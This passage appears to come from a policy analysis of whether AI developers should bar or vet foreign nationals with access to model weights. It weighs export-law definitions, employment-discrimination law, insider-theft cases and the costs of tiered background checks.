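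| Silicon Valley technology workers with a college education who were born abroad | About 70% | Cited in November 2025 | Kraus |
| AI researchers with doctorates in the United States who were born abroad | More than half | Cited in March 2025 | Institute for Progress |

A Chinese-born researcher who became an American citizen ten years ago counts as foreign in the figures based on birthplace, but she is neither a foreign national nor a foreign person. A Canadian who earned his first degree at Stanford is both, but the figures based on degrees count him as American. A bar on foreign persons would probably remove less than 70 percent of a developer's researchers, because many people born abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents.

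Kraus also reports that people without US citizenship earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields. This is more relevant to a developer, but it reflects citizenship at graduation, and some graduates get green cards later. A company could find its own figure fairly quickly by comparing its personnel records with the list of people who can access the weights.

### Offices abroad

The weapons laboratories are all in the United States, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Europe and Asia. Most people in these offices are foreign persons under US export law, even if they work in their own country.

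If a developer bars foreign persons from its weights in California and applies the same rule in London, almost nobody in London can work on them. If it exempts London, a British researcher loses access when she transfers to San Francisco and regains it when she goes home. Her loyalties have not changed, so a rule with this exemption would do little for security.

British law would also make such a rule hard to apply. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits employers from discriminating by nationality, except through proportionate measures to safeguard national security. A developer might persuade a British tribunal that the exception covers a Russian citizen with ties to the Russian army. It would have much more trouble justifying a rule that treated a French engineer in London as a danger but not an American colleague.

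If weights became controlled again, sending a copy to the London office would be an ordinary export, regardless of who worked there. A London subsidiary could probably screen its staff from third countries for "substantive contacts" with embargoed countries instead of relying on nationality alone, but the company's California office could not screen its own staff this way.

### A bar on all foreign nationals

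Hardly anyone argues publicly for keeping every foreigner away from advanced models, although administration officials reportedly raised the idea before June 2026. Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, has called foreign nationals at AI companies a security concern, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. She argues that someone can learn what a company is working on, and with whom, without stealing a model. She wants more federal oversight, but it is unclear whether she would support a complete ban.

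A recent criminal case at OpenAI shows that the effect of a nationality bar depends on how it defines foreigners. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to The Straits Times. He is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident of the United States, so a bar on foreign persons, as export law defines them, would not have applied to him. A bar on foreign nationals, as the Energy Department defines them, would have applied because it covers permanent residents, but it would also exclude many people whom section 1324b protects.

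Neither version would stop a US citizen from stealing technology. Prosecutors charged an engineer who became a citizen in 2011 with stealing technology for detecting missile launches, according to the Justice Department's *Engineer Arrested for Allegedly Stealing Trade Secret Technology*.

The main drawback is the loss of talent. Six of the eight people who introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, were born outside the United States, according to Kraus. Birthplace is not citizenship, so this does not show how many a bar would have excluded. Still, researchers who can choose between employers in several countries would have good reason to avoid one that wouldn't let them use its best model. Khawam and Schnabel warn that China, the main alternative destination, recruits actively and has approached leading researchers who have no ties to the country.

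### A bar on citizens of a few countries

A developer could copy the statutory ban at the weapons laboratories and exclude only citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Neither S. 5601 nor Banks's letter proposes this for private companies. The best argument for it is the one senators make for the laboratories' ban, that a foreign government can pressure even an honest employee.

The bar would exclude far fewer people than one on all foreigners, and a Canadian could keep working. But it would not have applied to the Saudi engineer, whatever his immigration status. If it exempted permanent residents, as the laboratories' ban does, it would not have applied to Linwei Ding either when he copied Google's files. It is also the option most likely to lead to claims of national-origin discrimination, unless a law required it.

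The foreign nationals whom such rules exclude matter a great deal to the industry. According to Kraus, about a third of elite AI researchers come from India or China. He argues that only a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets, and that better security and vetting can deter them. He adds that China is already close behind, which limits what it can gain from copying. That last argument is reasonable for research methods but weaker for weights, because a stolen copy gives even a close rival a finished model without the cost of training it.

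Kraus's stronger point is that talented people keep working wherever they live. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, got good results from relatively modest computing resources, which he attributes largely to its staff. If an excluded researcher joined such a company, China would certainly gain her skills for years, while excluding her would have prevented a theft that she probably would never have committed. However, if she was one of the few people who could copy the weights, even a small probability of theft might outweigh the value of her work.

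### Vetting foreign staff according to their jobs

Khawam and Schnabel propose that developers examine people more closely as their access becomes more dangerous:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a comparison of their names with government lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or test models for help with weapons or hacking, would get a review of their contacts with certain countries.
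- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire, and checks would continue throughout their employment. Reviewers would use the national guidelines for security clearances, which consider foreign influence and money problems.

Developers would include this vetting in a technology control plan, like those other companies use when foreign staff work near controlled technology. Other industries log who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information on demand, so Khawam and Schnabel want developers to log prompts and answers as well.

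Kraus and the Institute for Progress also support vetting with government help, and the House amendment recommends a framework based on how sensitive each person's access is. The main advantage is that most foreign staff could keep working with little delay. The company could also focus its vetting on the people who could do the most damage.

Some cases would still need a licence, and the employee could not do the controlled work until officials decided. Arms-export rules are stricter, and the policy under them is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. A developer can't always predict which rules will cover a model's answer, so Khawam and Schnabel would probably bar Chinese citizens from some weapons-related tests, but not from models in general. The Chinese visa holder who tests for dangerous capabilities could therefore lose part of his work even after passing every check.

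The review of contacts could also exclude people by nationality in practice, because many Chinese engineers have regular contact with relatives in China. If most people who failed the review were of Chinese origin, the developer might have to show in court that the review was necessary for the job. Khawam and Schnabel discuss California's privacy law but not section 1324b or Title VII.

Which countries a review covers also matters. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that a member of the Saudi royal family wanted to hire the OpenAI engineer for an AI company starting in Saudi Arabia, and that the two were often in touch. A review limited to embargoed countries would not have asked about this contact. The clearance guidelines cover influence from any country, so a questionnaire based on them might have revealed it, but only if the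 engineer had answered honestly.

### Vetting everyone in the same job

Khawam and Schnabel write mainly about foreign persons, but a developer could apply the same levels to citizens and permanent residents. The table is based on the four physicists' jobs at an AI developer and on the assumption that the ban on four countries exempts permanent residents, as it does at the laboratories.

| Physicist and job | Bar on all foreign persons | Bar on citizens of four countries | Vetting only foreign persons | Vetting everyone |
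|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian, improves training | Excluded | No check | Review of contacts | Review of contacts |
| Chinese visa holder, tests for dangerous capabilities | Excluded | Excluded | Review of contacts, probably no weapons-related tests | Review of contacts, probably no weapons-related tests |
| Chinese permanent resident, runs the servers | No check | No check | No check | Questionnaire and continuing checks |
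| US-Iranian dual citizen, builds a coding product | No check | No check | No check | Basic screening |

The permanent resident who runs the servers has the most sensitive of the four jobs, because this person can load the weights with a colleague's approval. The developer would check this person only if it vetted everyone. The same would be true of an American-born engineer in that job, and most of the insiders whom prosecutors caught at the weapons laboratories were citizens.

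Equal vetting is also the easiest to defend under employment law, because the developer asks everyone in a job the same questions. The developer still has to judge the answers consistently. A manager who ignores one engineer's cousin in Ireland but removes another engineer because of a cousin in Taiwan would be discriminating, even if both filled out the same form.

None of the proposals in Congress would require AI developers to vet staff by nationality. S. 5601 comes closest because it would ask companies how they vet personnel, but it doesn't limit the question to foreigners. Banks's letter also concerns any malicious insider who could steal weights or hide a back door in software the military uses, although he names China as the main threat.

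Checking a developer's whole staff would mean more checks and more false alarms. In the 1990s, about 4 percent of the completed checks on the laboratories' visitors from sensitive countries found adverse information. At that rate, checks on 1,000 employees would produce 40 cases. The rate for a developer's whole staff would probably be lower. But even if two of those 40 employees were spies, the other 38 would be innocent. The laboratories usually let in visitors with adverse findings under extra precautions, and a developer could likewise give an employee less direct access while it investigated.

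Checks also take time. Foreign applicants from sensitive countries wait up to 60 days at Berkeley Lab. If a developer hired 500 people a year and each waited that long for access to sensitive systems, the delays would total about 82 person-years. Most recruits could do other work in the meantime, but the delays would still matter to a company racing its competitors. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express.

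The number of staff a developer needs to vet depends on how widely it shares its secrets. The Indian Express cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that anyone with access to its code could also see the technical details of many of its projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, and one person familiar with the matter said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. If 2,000 people can read the most valuable material, a developer has to examine all of them closely or accept the risk, whereas limiting access to 50 would make it practical to interview each of them every year, wherever they were born.
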